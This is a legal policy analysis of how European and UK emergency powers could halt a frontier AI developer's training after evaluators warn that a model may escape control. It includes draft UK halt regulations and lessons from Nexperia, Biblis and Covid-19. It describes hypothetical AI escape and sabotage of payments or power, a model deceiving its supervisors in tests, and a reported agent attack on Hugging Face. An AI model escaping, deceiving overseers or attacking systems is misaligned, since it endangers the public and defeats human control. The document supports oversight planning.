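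The pause would probably be vulnerable if the evaluators' warning were the only evidence. The case for it would be much stronger if an AI model had already shut down payment systems or power supplies in several countries, because the economic situation would be obvious and the Council could describe the pause as a way to prevent a second attack.

### How quickly a pause could bind the developer

The Council could act within the time the test case allows. If the Commission made its proposal in the first few days and the Council moved as quickly as it did on the October 2022 regulation, a pause could stop the training cluster within about a month of the warning. SAFE took far longer, so speed depends on how much the governments agree.

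A pause that covered only training would let the developer's staff in Paris keep using the unreleased model for the company's research engineering, because using a finished model to write code is not a training run. A separate clause would have to restrict internal use and name who could enter the premises to check. The regulation would not bind the data centre in the UK or the parent company in the United States.

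A final judgment would almost certainly come too late to matter to the developer, because six months of training restrictions would end long before it. The Council adopted the profits levy in October 2022, and four years later the case before the Court of Justice had only reached the Advocate General's Opinion. The developer's best hope would be to persuade a court to suspend the regulation at the start, so the Council's legal risk would lie mostly in the first few weeks.

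## Emergency powers of national governments inside the EU

A pause under Article 122 could fail in court because its real aim is public safety, which the treaties leave mostly to the member states. National governments also have the police and public-order officials that the Commission lacks, and general powers to close premises or give orders to companies. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the clause on national security, also requires the EU to respect other essential state functions, such as maintaining law and order. To close an office in Paris immediately, French ministers would need a French law that allows it, and they would have to stay within the limits that EU law places on national measures.

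### How far security excuses a government from EU law

Article 346 TFEU lets a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm the country's essential security interests. It also permits measures connected with making or trading arms, but only those on a list the Council drew up in 1958, which does not include general-purpose AI models. The rule on information could be more useful, because a government could use it to withhold parts of the evaluators' evidence from the Commission.

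Article 347 covers war, international tension that threatens war, and serious internal disturbances that affect law and order. Governments must consult each other about how to keep the measures they take in these situations from disrupting the internal market. An unreleased model that has harmed nobody does not create such a situation, but an escaped model that cut off power to several cities might.

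If the Commission thinks a government is misusing either article, it can go straight to the Court of Justice, which hears the case in private. The Commission did so in 1994 over Greece's embargo on what is now North Macedonia. The Court refused to suspend the embargo while the case was pending, and the dispute ended before a judgment.

Most national emergency measures rely on the ordinary exceptions to free movement, which include public security. The Court of Justice interprets these exceptions narrowly. In *Église de scientologie* (2000), it required a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), it held that Hungary could not block the purchase of a quarry company to protect the local supply of gravel, because that supply was not such an interest.

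A government cannot avoid this scrutiny simply by calling its measure a matter of national security. The UK made that argument in *Privacy International* (2020), a case about the bulk collection of communications data. The Court held that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a state from EU law.

Halting internal research would restrict little trade, since nobody outside the company buys the model. The free movement rules would matter more if the Paris staff used a cluster in another member state, because stopping the cluster would interrupt a cross-border service. In a declared internal market emergency, IMERA's list of forbidden restrictions would also apply.

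The developer would also cite the AI Act against a national halt order. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorises the restriction. But the developer would argue against the Commission that the Act does not cover unreleased models, and if that is right, it is hard to see why the Act should stop a government from regulating them. The developer might reply that Parliament and the Council excluded research to leave it unrestricted. The government's safest answer is Article 2(3), which preserves member states' powers over national security, but it would then have to show that national security was at stake.

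### The Dutch order against Nexperia

The nearest recent precedent is the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia ships more than 110 billion products a year, many of them simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company, acquired a majority stake in December 2019. In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, Karremans (2025), the economics minister at the time, gave parliament a timeline of the intervention.

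On 18 September 2025 the ministry received the first reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled. The reports also described advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on 25 September and issued an order on 30 September, 12 days after the first reports.

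The order rested on the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. The Act lets a minister give orders about goods if the minister considers this necessary to keep them available for an emergency. In *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025), Karremans explained that no specific emergency has to be in prospect, as long as one is conceivable. He had in mind a break in chip supplies from abroad after Europe had lost its own production.

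According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the order prohibited Nexperia for one year from relocating parts of the company, dismissing executives or making certain other decisions without the government's permission. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the order as a ban on changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel. The minister could also reverse decisions that harmed the company or its future in Europe, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). But normal production and exports had to continue. In a letter of 19 November, Karremans rejected reports that the state had taken control of Nexperia and compared the state's role to a supervisor's (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

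The chief executive, Zhang, lost his post through a separate court case. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes, to investigate the company. The court had provisionally suspended Zhang by the next day. After a hearing, it confirmed the suspension, appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. It later ordered a full investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the minister's order played no role in the court's decision, so the court's rulings do not settle whether the order was lawful.

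China responded on 4 October by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia does much of its chip cutting, packaging and testing there, and the resulting shortage stopped production at some of its customers. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after China began licensing exports again. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive step in talks with China. Nexperia still had to tell the minister about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

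In August 2026 the order was still suspended, but the court's limits on Wingtech's control remained, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Wingtech's revenue had fallen by 94 percent in the first half of the year, and the company was considering a claim under an investment treaty. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

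On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and allowed court-appointed officials to look for new investors. Wingtech says penalties can reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

### From a chipmaker to an AI laboratory

The Nexperia order shows that a European government can freeze a foreign-owned technology company's main decisions within two weeks, using evidence it keeps confidential. The Dutch government kept the order out of the press for 12 days. A similar order could bar an AI developer from moving chips, senior researchers or model weights abroad. Secrecy would be essential, because engineers can copy weights much faster than a chipmaker can move a factory.

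The order's reach depended on where Nexperia had its head office. Oualhadj and Karremans' *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), an exchange of parliamentary questions and answers, explains that the order worked through the head office's control over its subsidiaries and that the board's cooperation was very important. Even so, the Chinese subsidiaries in effect broke away. In the test case, the head office is American, and a European subsidiary cannot instruct its parent.

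Karremans used the Goods Availability Act to keep a company working, so the case does not show whether a minister could use the Act to stop research. But the original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), includes intangible things among "goods" and lets a minister forbid any change to a good or to the way its holder uses it. Model weights are intangible, and training changes them at every step, so an order not to change them would be an order to stop training.

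A minister can also require a change in how someone uses a good. A Dutch data centre might have to give its computing capacity to hospitals, which no EU supply-crisis law can require. To enforce the Act, inspectors may enter any workplace at any time, and the minister can have a forbidden activity stopped at the offender's expense. The original text also provides for up to two years in prison for deliberate disobedience. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs appointed its inspectors on the same day as the Nexperia order, in its *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025).

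The minister can use this power only to keep goods available, for example by reserving scarce computing capacity for hospitals. A court would probably strike down an order that froze a model because it was dangerous, since the order would not serve that purpose.

### France

French law has powers better suited to a threat to public safety. A 2023 law rewrote the requisition rules in the Defence Code. The government can now requisition any person or company, and any goods or services, to counter a present or foreseeable threat to the population or to activities essential to the life of the nation. It does so by decree in the Council of Ministers, the weekly cabinet meeting. The government can act before any harm occurs, so the evaluators' warning could be enough if ministers found it credible.

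A requisition makes someone provide something, so it works better as a steering order than as a halt order. The government could require the developer's staff to give inspectors accounts and help them run safety tests. It could also requisition a training cluster in France and use the chips for those tests, which would halt the developer's training run while the tests were using them. Requisitioning the chips only to leave them idle would be harder to defend, because the government may take only what it needs to counter the threat. It would also have to pay compensation.

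Prefects, who represent the central government in each department, have a broader power. In an urgent case, when ordinary means no longer suffice, a prefect can requisition goods, services and people, and order any other useful measure until the danger to public order ends. An actual or foreseeable threat to public safety is enough to justify this. If a company refuses to comply, which is a crime, the prefect can have the order carried out directly.

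Prefects have often used this power during strikes. In October 2010 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, declined to suspend an order that sent staff back to a fuel depot supplying Charles de Gaulle airport. Using it to stop lawful research would be new, although the words "any useful measure" could cover it.

Declaring a state of emergency would give the French government little extra power over frontier AI. Under a 1955 law, the Council of Ministers can declare one for 12 days if serious breaches of public order create imminent danger, or if there is a public calamity. Only Parliament can extend it. The law allows house arrest, searches and the closure of meeting places, but it does not allow the government to stop a company's work. Article 16 of the constitution gives the president much wider powers, but only if a serious and immediate threat has interrupted the normal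 working of the state's institutions.

French courts have also long allowed the government to exceed its normal powers in exceptional circumstances. The government relied on this doctrine in May 2024, when it blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots. The Conseil d'État annulled the block in April 2025. It accepted that the prime minister could suspend a social network in such circumstances, but only if no less restrictive measure was immediately available, and only until one could be put in place. A halt to AI research would be more likely to survive review if the decree set an end date and explained why tests alone would not be enough. Exceptional circumstances may still be harder to establish for AI, because the evaluators are predicting a danger, while the riots in New Caledonia had already killed people.

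### Germany

German federal emergency law deals mainly with war and threats to the constitutional order. The Bundestag needs a two-thirds majority to declare a state of tension, the stage before a state of defence, and the laws that secure economic supplies in a crisis are mainly for defence. The Federal Requisitioning Act also covers an impending threat to the existence of the state or its democratic order. A court might accept that an escaped model posed such a threat, but would probably find a predicted threat from the next model too remote.

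The states' police laws fit the test case better. Each has a general clause that lets the authorities take whatever measures are necessary against a concrete danger to public safety. A concrete danger is a situation that is sufficiently likely to cause harm in the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be. A modest chance of losing control of a powerful model could therefore count as a danger, provided the assessment is based on facts.

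If the authorities have grounds to suspect a danger but cannot yet tell whether it exists, they can normally investigate and take provisional measures. The evaluators' warning fits this situation well. A state authority could send in experts to test the model and order the training run stopped while they worked. It could direct the order at both the developer, whose conduct creates the risk, and the data centre's operator, who controls the machines.

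The general clause becomes a weaker legal basis the longer a severe measure lasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many German courts accepted a similarly broad clause in the infection law as a basis for the first closures, and the Bundestag added more specific rules in November 2020. The general clause might support a halt of a few weeks, but repeated renewals would need a new law.

Germany has temporarily shut down a dangerous technology before. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the federal and state governments had the country's seven oldest reactors taken offline for three months. The state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop its two reactors at Biblis, and RWE complied but sued. In February 2013 the state's highest administrative court found the order unlawful because the state had not given RWE a hearing and had not established the danger that the Atomic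 Energy Act required for such an order.

The Biblis order lasted longer than the 60 days in the test case, and the judgment came almost two years after the order was issued. A government could therefore get the halt it wanted even if it later lost the lawsuit. However, RWE did not ask a court to lift the order immediately, and an AI developer competing with rivals almost certainly would.

### The Paris office and the training cluster

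In Paris, the strongest combination is a requisition decree to give inspectors access and a public-order measure to stop the developer from using the model internally. The authorities could prepare both within days. The developer could then ask an administrative judge for an urgent ruling, which the judge should give within 48 hours if a fundamental freedom is at stake.

The inspection would be easier to defend than the halt. To justify the halt, the government would have to show that the Paris staff's use of the current model was speeding up development of the next version, which is plausible given how much of the research engineering the model does. Banning only that engineering would be more proportionate than closing the office, since safety researchers could continue their work.

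The powers over the cluster depend on which country it is in. If it is in France, the same powers apply. If it is near Frankfurt, the authorities in Hesse could probably stop the run for a few weeks while experts tested the model. To justify the full 60 days, they would need test results that confirmed the danger or left a serious suspicion unresolved. In light of Biblis, they should also give the company a hearing, even if it lasts only a few hours.

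That hearing would give the company time to copy the weights. The authorities could reduce this risk by first ordering the operator to cut the cluster's outside connections, then hearing the company before deciding on the longer halt. France and Hesse would also have to act at the same time, because the American parent could start copying the weights as soon as it learned of the first order.

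## The UK Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the nearest British equivalent of the French and German public-safety powers. It lets ministers respond to an emergency by making temporary law, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has seen it. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, and a 60-day halt to AI research would be well within their scope. It is less clear whether ministers could make such regulations before anything has gone wrong.

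The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) confirmed in July that no government had ever used Part 2, even in the Covid-19 pandemic, and ministers do not appear to have used it since. Governments prefer laws written for one sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already scrutinised them and the people subject to them know what they contain. Frontier AI has no such law. Because there are no past uses or court rulings, any interpretation of Part 2 rests on its wording and on official guidance.

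### The closed list of harms

Section 19 of UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) recognises three kinds of emergency. One is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK, in one of its four nations or in an English region. Another is a similar threat to the environment, through contamination or the destruction of plants or animals. The last is war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Terrorism in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so an accidental escape by an AI model would not qualify. The authorities in the test case would have to rely on human welfare. An event counts as a threat to welfare only if it brings, or could bring, at least one of these harms:

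- people dying, falling ill or being injured
- people losing their homes
- property damage
- interruptions to supplies of food, water, money, fuel or other energy
- breakdowns in communications, transport or health services.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* describe this list as exhaustive. It does not include loss of control over an AI system or the theft of model weights. A Secretary of State can extend the list only by adding the disruption of another supply, system, facility or service, and only after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft. A minister could therefore add the disruption of cloud computing, but not loss of control itself.

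The definition also covers events that only "may cause" the harm, and events outside the UK, so a training run in California could be an emergency in British law. The Emergency Powers Act 1920, which the 2004 Act replaced, required interference with food, water, fuel, light or transport that deprived people of the essentials of life. A warning about a computer program would probably not have met that test.

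### Who makes the regulations

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on the advice of ministers, principally the Home Secretary. A senior minister can make them alone if the delay in arranging an Order might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct its prevention. The Prime Minister, any Secretary of State and the Commissioners of the Treasury count as senior ministers.

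*The Amber Book* (UK Government, 2025), the manual for central crisis management, sets out the steps for preparing emergency regulations. The department leading the response first establishes that existing powers are insufficient, then drafts the regulations. Ministers agree the wording in COBR (the government's crisis meetings), and government legislative drafters review it. Ministers must also consult the devolved governments if the regulations affect them, unless the matter is too urgent. None of these steps has a minimum length, so officials with a draft ready could probably complete them within a day or two.

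Under section 21, the emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. New legal provision must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it, and the need must be urgent. The regulations must open with a statement in which the minister describes the emergency and declares that these conditions are met and that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights.

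### What the regulations can do

Section 22 allows any kind of provision that an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative could make, so long as the minister considers it appropriate for dealing with the emergency. The clearest textual ground for a halt order is one of the section's listed examples, under which regulations may "prohibit, or enable the prohibition of, other specified activities". Training and using a model are both activities. The regulations need not name the model, because they can set out how a minister will specify it later.

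These words probably cover more than people gathering or moving about, because the bans on movement, assemblies and travel that precede them illustrate a wider power rather than limit it. The developer's lawyers would argue for the narrower reading, since courts sometimes read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind.

The Act supports steering orders equally well. Regulations can empower officials to give written or oral directions. They can also let the state requisition property and, unlike the French rules, need not provide for compensation. As in France, the government could interrupt the training run by using the data centre's chips for safety tests. Section 22 also allows the destruction of property, but deleting the weights would be very hard to justify, because nobody could reverse it if the warning proved wrong and the American parent might have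 a copy anyway.

Section 23 requires every provision to be proportionate to the part of the emergency it addresses. It also bars regulations from imposing military service, banning strikes, changing criminal procedure, or amending Part 2 of the Act or the Human Rights Act. Regulations can create offences only for disobeying the regulations or obstructing someone carrying them out. The maximum penalty is three months in prison and a level 5 fine, which is unlimited in England and Wales but £5,000 in Scotland.

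Those penalties are light for a company of this size, although its London managers might well fear prison. The government would not have to rely on prosecution, because the regulations could authorise officials to enter a building and disconnect the machines. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* describes Part 2 as "widely regarded as inadequate in case of war", but halting one company's research for two months is a much smaller task.

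### Thirty days at a time

A minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. Under section 27, they lapse seven days after being laid unless both Houses have approved them. If either House is away for more than five days after the minister makes the regulations, it must return early. The unelected House of Lords can only delay most Acts, but it could end a halt under Part 2 by withholding its approval. The two Houses together can also amend or cancel the regulations at any time.

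Even with approval, emergency regulations expire after 30 days under section 26. Ministers can make new ones, so a 60-day halt would take two consecutive sets and four votes in Parliament. The second set must satisfy all the conditions again. If the first month had passed without incident, the developer would argue that an emergency cannot be "about to occur" indefinitely. By then, the government would want new evidence from the inspections, such as a test in which the model tried to deceive its supervisors.

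The Covid-19 Inquiry has recommended that the government consider using Part 2 as a stopgap in the early stages of a serious emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law. Using Part 2 this way would suit the test case, since the first 30 days would give Parliament time to debate an Act on unreleased models. The Cabinet Office is reviewing Part 2 and has asked whether its conditions are still appropriate. The government's response is due by late December 2026, and any change to the conditions would need an Act.

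Section 30 makes emergency regulations easier to challenge than an Act of Parliament. It treats them as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act, even when they amend an Act, so a court can strike them down for breaching Convention rights.

### Whether the evaluators' warning is enough

Section 19 covers a "situation" that threatens serious damage, as well as an event. A minister who wanted to act could argue that such a situation already exists, because the company is working towards a model that evaluators believe may escape and that could then cut off electricity or payments. On this reading, the emergency is already occurring, just as a cracked dam is an emergency before it bursts, and the minister does not have to show that an escape is close.

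Section 21 also allows preventive regulations, which implies that ministers need not wait for damage to occur. Official guidance from Ready Scotland confirms that they can use the powers pre-emptively, to prevent or limit "an expected emergency".

The developer would reply that, unlike the dam, the next version of the model does not exist yet. Under the Act, the consequences of an emergency need only be possible, but the emergency must at least be about to occur. If the possibility of a dangerous event next month counted as a dangerous situation today, the words "about to occur" would add almost nothing, and ministers could make emergency law about any laboratory that handles something hazardous. The evaluators have also predicted only that an emergency "may" happen, which is less certain than an "expected" one. Courts tend to read narrowly any power that lets ministers make law without Parliament,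 and this one also lets them override Acts.

The developer could add that people who work on AI emergencies do not think such a power exists, but their statements are weak evidence about Part 2. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Burges Salmon. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records the Labour MP Alex Sobel telling colleagues in June that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre". Sobel wanted a standing power that ministers could use at once, whereas Part 2 gives them no power over a data centre until they have made regulations.

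Much depends on which harm the minister names. A model that escapes by copying itself to another computer does not, by that act alone, hurt anyone or stop a listed service. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an actual intrusion into a company, but it would hardly count as serious damage to human welfare in the UK. The minister would have to connect the escape to a harm on the Act's list. The most plausible would be disruption of payments, electricity, communications or hospitals, since a model with strong hacking skills could attack all of them through their computer systems.

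Besides the evaluators' conclusion, a minister should therefore have the test results behind it, an estimate of when the next version will be able to escape, and proof that the current model can already break into systems like those that run banks or power grids. A second opinion would help, from the AI Security Institute or the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises COBR. The developer would quote the House of Lords Library's report in January that experts thought AI systems could not yet undermine human control. The government could respond by citing the incidents of the following summer.

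Most of this evidence is inside the company, which may refuse to share it. Ministers could begin with regulations that only require the company to give inspectors access, because a milder measure is easier to defend as proportionate. But ministers can make even those regulations only in an emergency, and they might be unable to establish that there is one without the evidence inspectors would collect.

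The developer has the better argument if the only evidence is the warning in the test case. The argument for using Part 2 would be stronger if the evaluators could say when the danger would arise, for example because the training run was due to finish in three weeks, and if the current model had already tried to evade its controls in tests. Once a model had escaped and was attacking British networks, Part 2 would almost certainly apply.

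### Whether other laws come first

Part 2 carries a presumption that ministers will not make emergency regulations where existing law is adequate, as the Cabinet Office notes explain. Ministers do not have to try the other law and fail, however. Under section 21 it is enough that:

- relying on the other law would risk serious delay
- finding out whether it applies would risk serious delay
- it might be "insufficiently effective".

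If government lawyers could not agree in time whether another statute covered a training run, their disagreement would therefore help the minister show that regulations were necessary.

The alternatives in the test case are poor. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a trigger event, meaning a change of control over a company or asset, and the developer has not changed owner. Export controls may restrict sending the weights abroad, but they do not stop anyone training a model in Britain. Health and safety inspectors can stop work that carries a risk of serious personal injury, but using that power against software whose danger to people is so indirect would be hard to justify.

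Parliament may soon narrow the gap. The government has proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, one would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Another would let ministers order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to disable a risky supplier's products (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The Bill was still before Parliament in mid-November (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). If the inspection power becomes law, ministers will find it harder to justify using Part 2 just to send in inspectors.

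The developer could also argue that Parliament had time to pass a short emergency Act. Under UK Government guidance, officials should consider emergency powers when there is too little time to legislate in the normal way or a practical barrier to doing so. But section 21 requires the regulations to be compared only with existing legislation, so the possibility of passing a new Act would not by itself make them unlawful.

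### Staff, servers and machines abroad

Emergency regulations would bind everyone at the London office, regardless of their nationality or who owns the company. The regulations could forbid those staff to use the unreleased model even when it runs on computers in America, because the person instructing the model is in London. But they could not stop a colleague in San Francisco from doing the same work, or a London researcher who flew to California from continuing it there. A ban on such travel would be very hard to justify.

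The data centre is easier to regulate because the machines are in the UK. Regulations could bind its operator as well as the developer, and require the operator to block remote access from abroad. The developer's overseas engineers would then be unable to restart the training run or copy the weights, even though British law would not bind them personally.

The regulations probably cannot cover machines abroad. An Act of Parliament can regulate conduct in other countries, and section 22 allows any provision that an Act could make. But section 23 requires the regulations to state which parts of the UK they cover, and the only places section 22 mentions outside the UK's land area are the surrounding waters and seabed. A court would probably conclude that Parliament did not intend ministers to use the regulations to govern a data centre in Texas.

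The regulations should cover the whole UK, because otherwise the developer could move its work from one region to another. Under section 24, UK-wide regulations require a coordinator for each of the nine English regions and for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so halting one company would involve 12 appointments.

The limited reach also weakens the case on proportionality. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government rejected an AI "kill switch", arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available or were developed elsewhere. The developer would quote this in court. Ministers would have to show that losing the London researchers or the British chips would slow the next version, or that the American government was stopping the rest of the development.

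### An outline of halt regulations

Recent proposals offer some of the wording. Sobel, in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, covers the shutdown of data centres and of "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre". That might miss a model still in training, which is not yet in use. The campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit "development, deployment, and operation", which is closer to what a halt needs, though the Bill is meant to be permanent. Regulations for the test case could contain the following:

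1. *Opening statement.* The emergency is a situation in which an AI model under development may escape human control and disrupt supplies of money and energy, communications and health services in the UK.
2. *Extent and duration.* The regulations apply throughout the UK for 30 days, unless the Secretary of State ends them sooner.
3. *Halt.* Nobody in the UK may train the named model, its successor or any model derived from either, or use them for research. The ban includes work on computers abroad. The developer may not start another training run above a stated amount of compute.
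4. *Preservation.* Nobody may delete, alter or move the weights, the saved copies from training or the records of how staff used the model.
5. *Data centre.* The operator must disconnect the developer's machines from outside networks and keep them powered for inspection. Other customers' services continue.
6. *Inspection.* Named inspectors may enter the premises, question staff and test the model with the same access that employees have. They must protect trade secrets.
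7. *Exceptions.* The developer may keep selling its older models and may carry out safety research that the inspectors approve.
8. *Review.* The Secretary of State must reconsider the halt every week and lift any part that is no longer needed.
9. *Offences.* Disobeying the regulations or obstructing an inspector carries up to three months in prison or a fine.
10. *Coordinators.* A senior minister appoints the 12 coordinators.

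The draft bans other large training runs because, when OpenAI's own restrictions cut the computing for one model, its teams moved work to others. A court would be most likely to strike out this part, since it stops work that the evaluators never warned about. A safer draft would let the developer start another run once inspectors had checked that it was not the same project under a different name.

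Officials would need to act before the developer could copy the weights abroad. Because directions can be oral, the minister could sign the regulations in the evening and have an official telephone the data centre immediately, directing it to cut its outside connections. Inspectors could reach the London office the next morning, while the government laid the regulations before Parliament.

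## Why the UK passed new laws in recent emergencies instead

British ministers wanted sweeping powers within days when Covid-19 struck in March 2020 and when a steelworks was threatened with closure in April 2025. Both times they asked Parliament for a new Act instead of using Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Since ministers didn't use Part 2 even in a pandemic, they may well not use it after a warning about an AI model.

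### The decision of March 2020

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making, uses official papers to reconstruct the choice to pass new laws. On 5 February 2020 COBR decided to plan an emergency bill. A 2016 exercise called Cygnus had already led officials to draft one for an influenza pandemic. On 10 February ministers used public health law to make the first coronavirus regulations, which let officials screen and detain travellers with symptoms.

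COBR settled on a bill on 26 February. On 2 March it ruled out the 2004 Act because there was still time to legislate. The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March, MPs first debated it on 23 March, and it became law two days later.

The Coronavirus Act 2020 let retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly and gave the Treasury the authority it used to set up the furlough scheme, which subsidised wages. It also gave ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland the same power to make public health regulations that UK and Welsh ministers already had. It did not contain a specific power to impose a Covid-19 lockdown.

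The Health Secretary imposed England's lockdown on 26 March under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. He used an urgent procedure under which regulations take effect at once and lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. The 28 days exclude long adjournments, and the Commons did not debate the lockdown regulations until 4 May, 39 days after they took effect. Under the 2004 Act, both Houses would have had to approve them within seven days of receiving them.

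### The reasons ministers gave, and those they kept private

In public, ministers argued that the 2004 Act was meant for unexpected emergencies. Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, told MPs that it was designed for "an unexpected bolt from the blue", whereas Covid-19 was a developing threat. He thought a court might object to its use because the government had foreseen some of what it would need. The health department added that the Act was a last resort, and was unnecessary because there was time to pass a bill and ministers had other options.

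In *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020), the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee thought the choice to pass a new law instead of using the 2004 Act looked political rather than legal, because the Act's test is only whether existing legislation is adequate. Aileen McHarg, a professor of public law at Durham, told the committee that a pandemic clearly fell within the Act, whose explanatory notes give an epidemic as an example.

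The government gave further reasons in private. In a note for the COBR meeting of 2 March, officials doubted that they could show urgency, because the peak of the epidemic was probably eight weeks away. Their main argument for a bill was that Parliament could scrutinise it beforehand, but they also noted that the 2004 Act would bring "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny". According to the Prime Minister's briefing, using the Act would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". The briefing also recorded that Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the Commons, preferred the 2004 Act, but on 19 March he told MPs that it would not have worked.

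In June, Lent (2020) asked in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid* whether the 2004 Act's emphasis on scrutiny had put ministers off using it. In August Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, wrote to the committee that the new Act gave greater legal certainty, whereas regulations under the 2004 Act would have faced short deadlines, possible amendment by Parliament and challenge in court. The committee found it "troubling" that she gave these safeguards as a reason for not using the 2004 Act. The legal scholars Moosavian, Walker and Blick concluded that ministers had neglected the most suitable emergency code for intolerable reasons.

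The official papers partly support the critics, since they show that ministers wanted to avoid repeated votes. Ministers also had a respectable argument that a bill gives Parliament its say before the powers exist. But Parliament had no say beforehand on the lockdown itself, which ministers imposed through regulations.

### The courts and the defenders of the choice

The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the lockdown in court. In *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another* (Court of Appeal, 2020), his lawyers argued that the 1984 Act did not allow restrictions on the whole population, and that ministers could have used the 2004 Act. The judges thought the second point appeared to be correct, although they had not heard detailed argument on it. But they held that the 1984 Act also covered the lockdown and that ministers could choose between the two Acts, so the point did not help Dolan.

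*Dolan* would help a minister who wanted to use Part 2 against an AI developer. The government already lists loss of control as an AI risk, so the developer could quote Gove and argue that a foreseen danger is not an emergency. The judges' remark suggests that this argument is weak, since the government had also foreseen the pandemic. They also held that a list of examples in the 1984 Act did not narrow the general power preceding it. The 2004 Act has a similar structure, so *Dolan* supports reading its power to prohibit "other specified activities" broadly enough to cover AI training.

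Some experts thought ministers were right to avoid the 2004 Act. Jeff King, a law professor, told a parliamentary committee that monthly renewal would have been untenable for the powers that Scotland and Northern Ireland needed. An independent commission, whose report the Bingham Centre published, also concluded that the Act was not generally suitable for public health emergencies. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, told the Inquiry that using the Act would have prevented the four governments from responding flexibly to a virus that spread unevenly. Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister at the time, would instead prefer a single UK-wide approach in a future pandemic.

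These defences are much weaker in the test case. A 60-day halt would need only one renewal, and an escaped model would pose the same threat across the UK. More importantly, ministers in 2020 could fall back on the 1984 Act, but no comparable law exists for frontier AI.

### Using Part 2 as a stopgap

In September 2020, the Commons committee had already proposed using Part 2 as a stopgap, as the Covid-19 Inquiry later did. Edward Argar, a health minister, objected that in March 2020 nobody knew when Parliament would be able to meet again after its recess, so it was better to pass the bill while Parliament was sitting.

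Hallett reached no firm view on whether the 2004 Act would have been the better choice. In March 2026 the UK Government agreed to consider the stopgap idea, and whether to adjust the Act's safeguards, in the review due by March 2027. It also promised to review its guidance on when ministers can use Part 2. That guidance may matter as much as any amendment, because in 2020 officials understood it to mean that a bill "must be used in preference" whenever Parliament could pass one quickly enough. Parliament passed a bill in a day in 2025, so on that reading the guidance would leave Part 2 for emergencies in which Parliament cannot meet or even a day is too long to wait.

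### The steel Act of April 2025

British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe in the north of England. A blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart, so the government wanted to act before the raw materials ran out. It recalled Parliament from its Easter break, and the Commons met at 11 a.m. on Saturday 12 April 2025. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, presented the bill, and MPs began their main debate on it that day, according to Hansard's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025). The bill became law by that evening.

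The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that Parliament had not been recalled for a Saturday sitting since the Falklands War in 1982. The Act has ten sections on five pages, and both Houses passed it without amendment.

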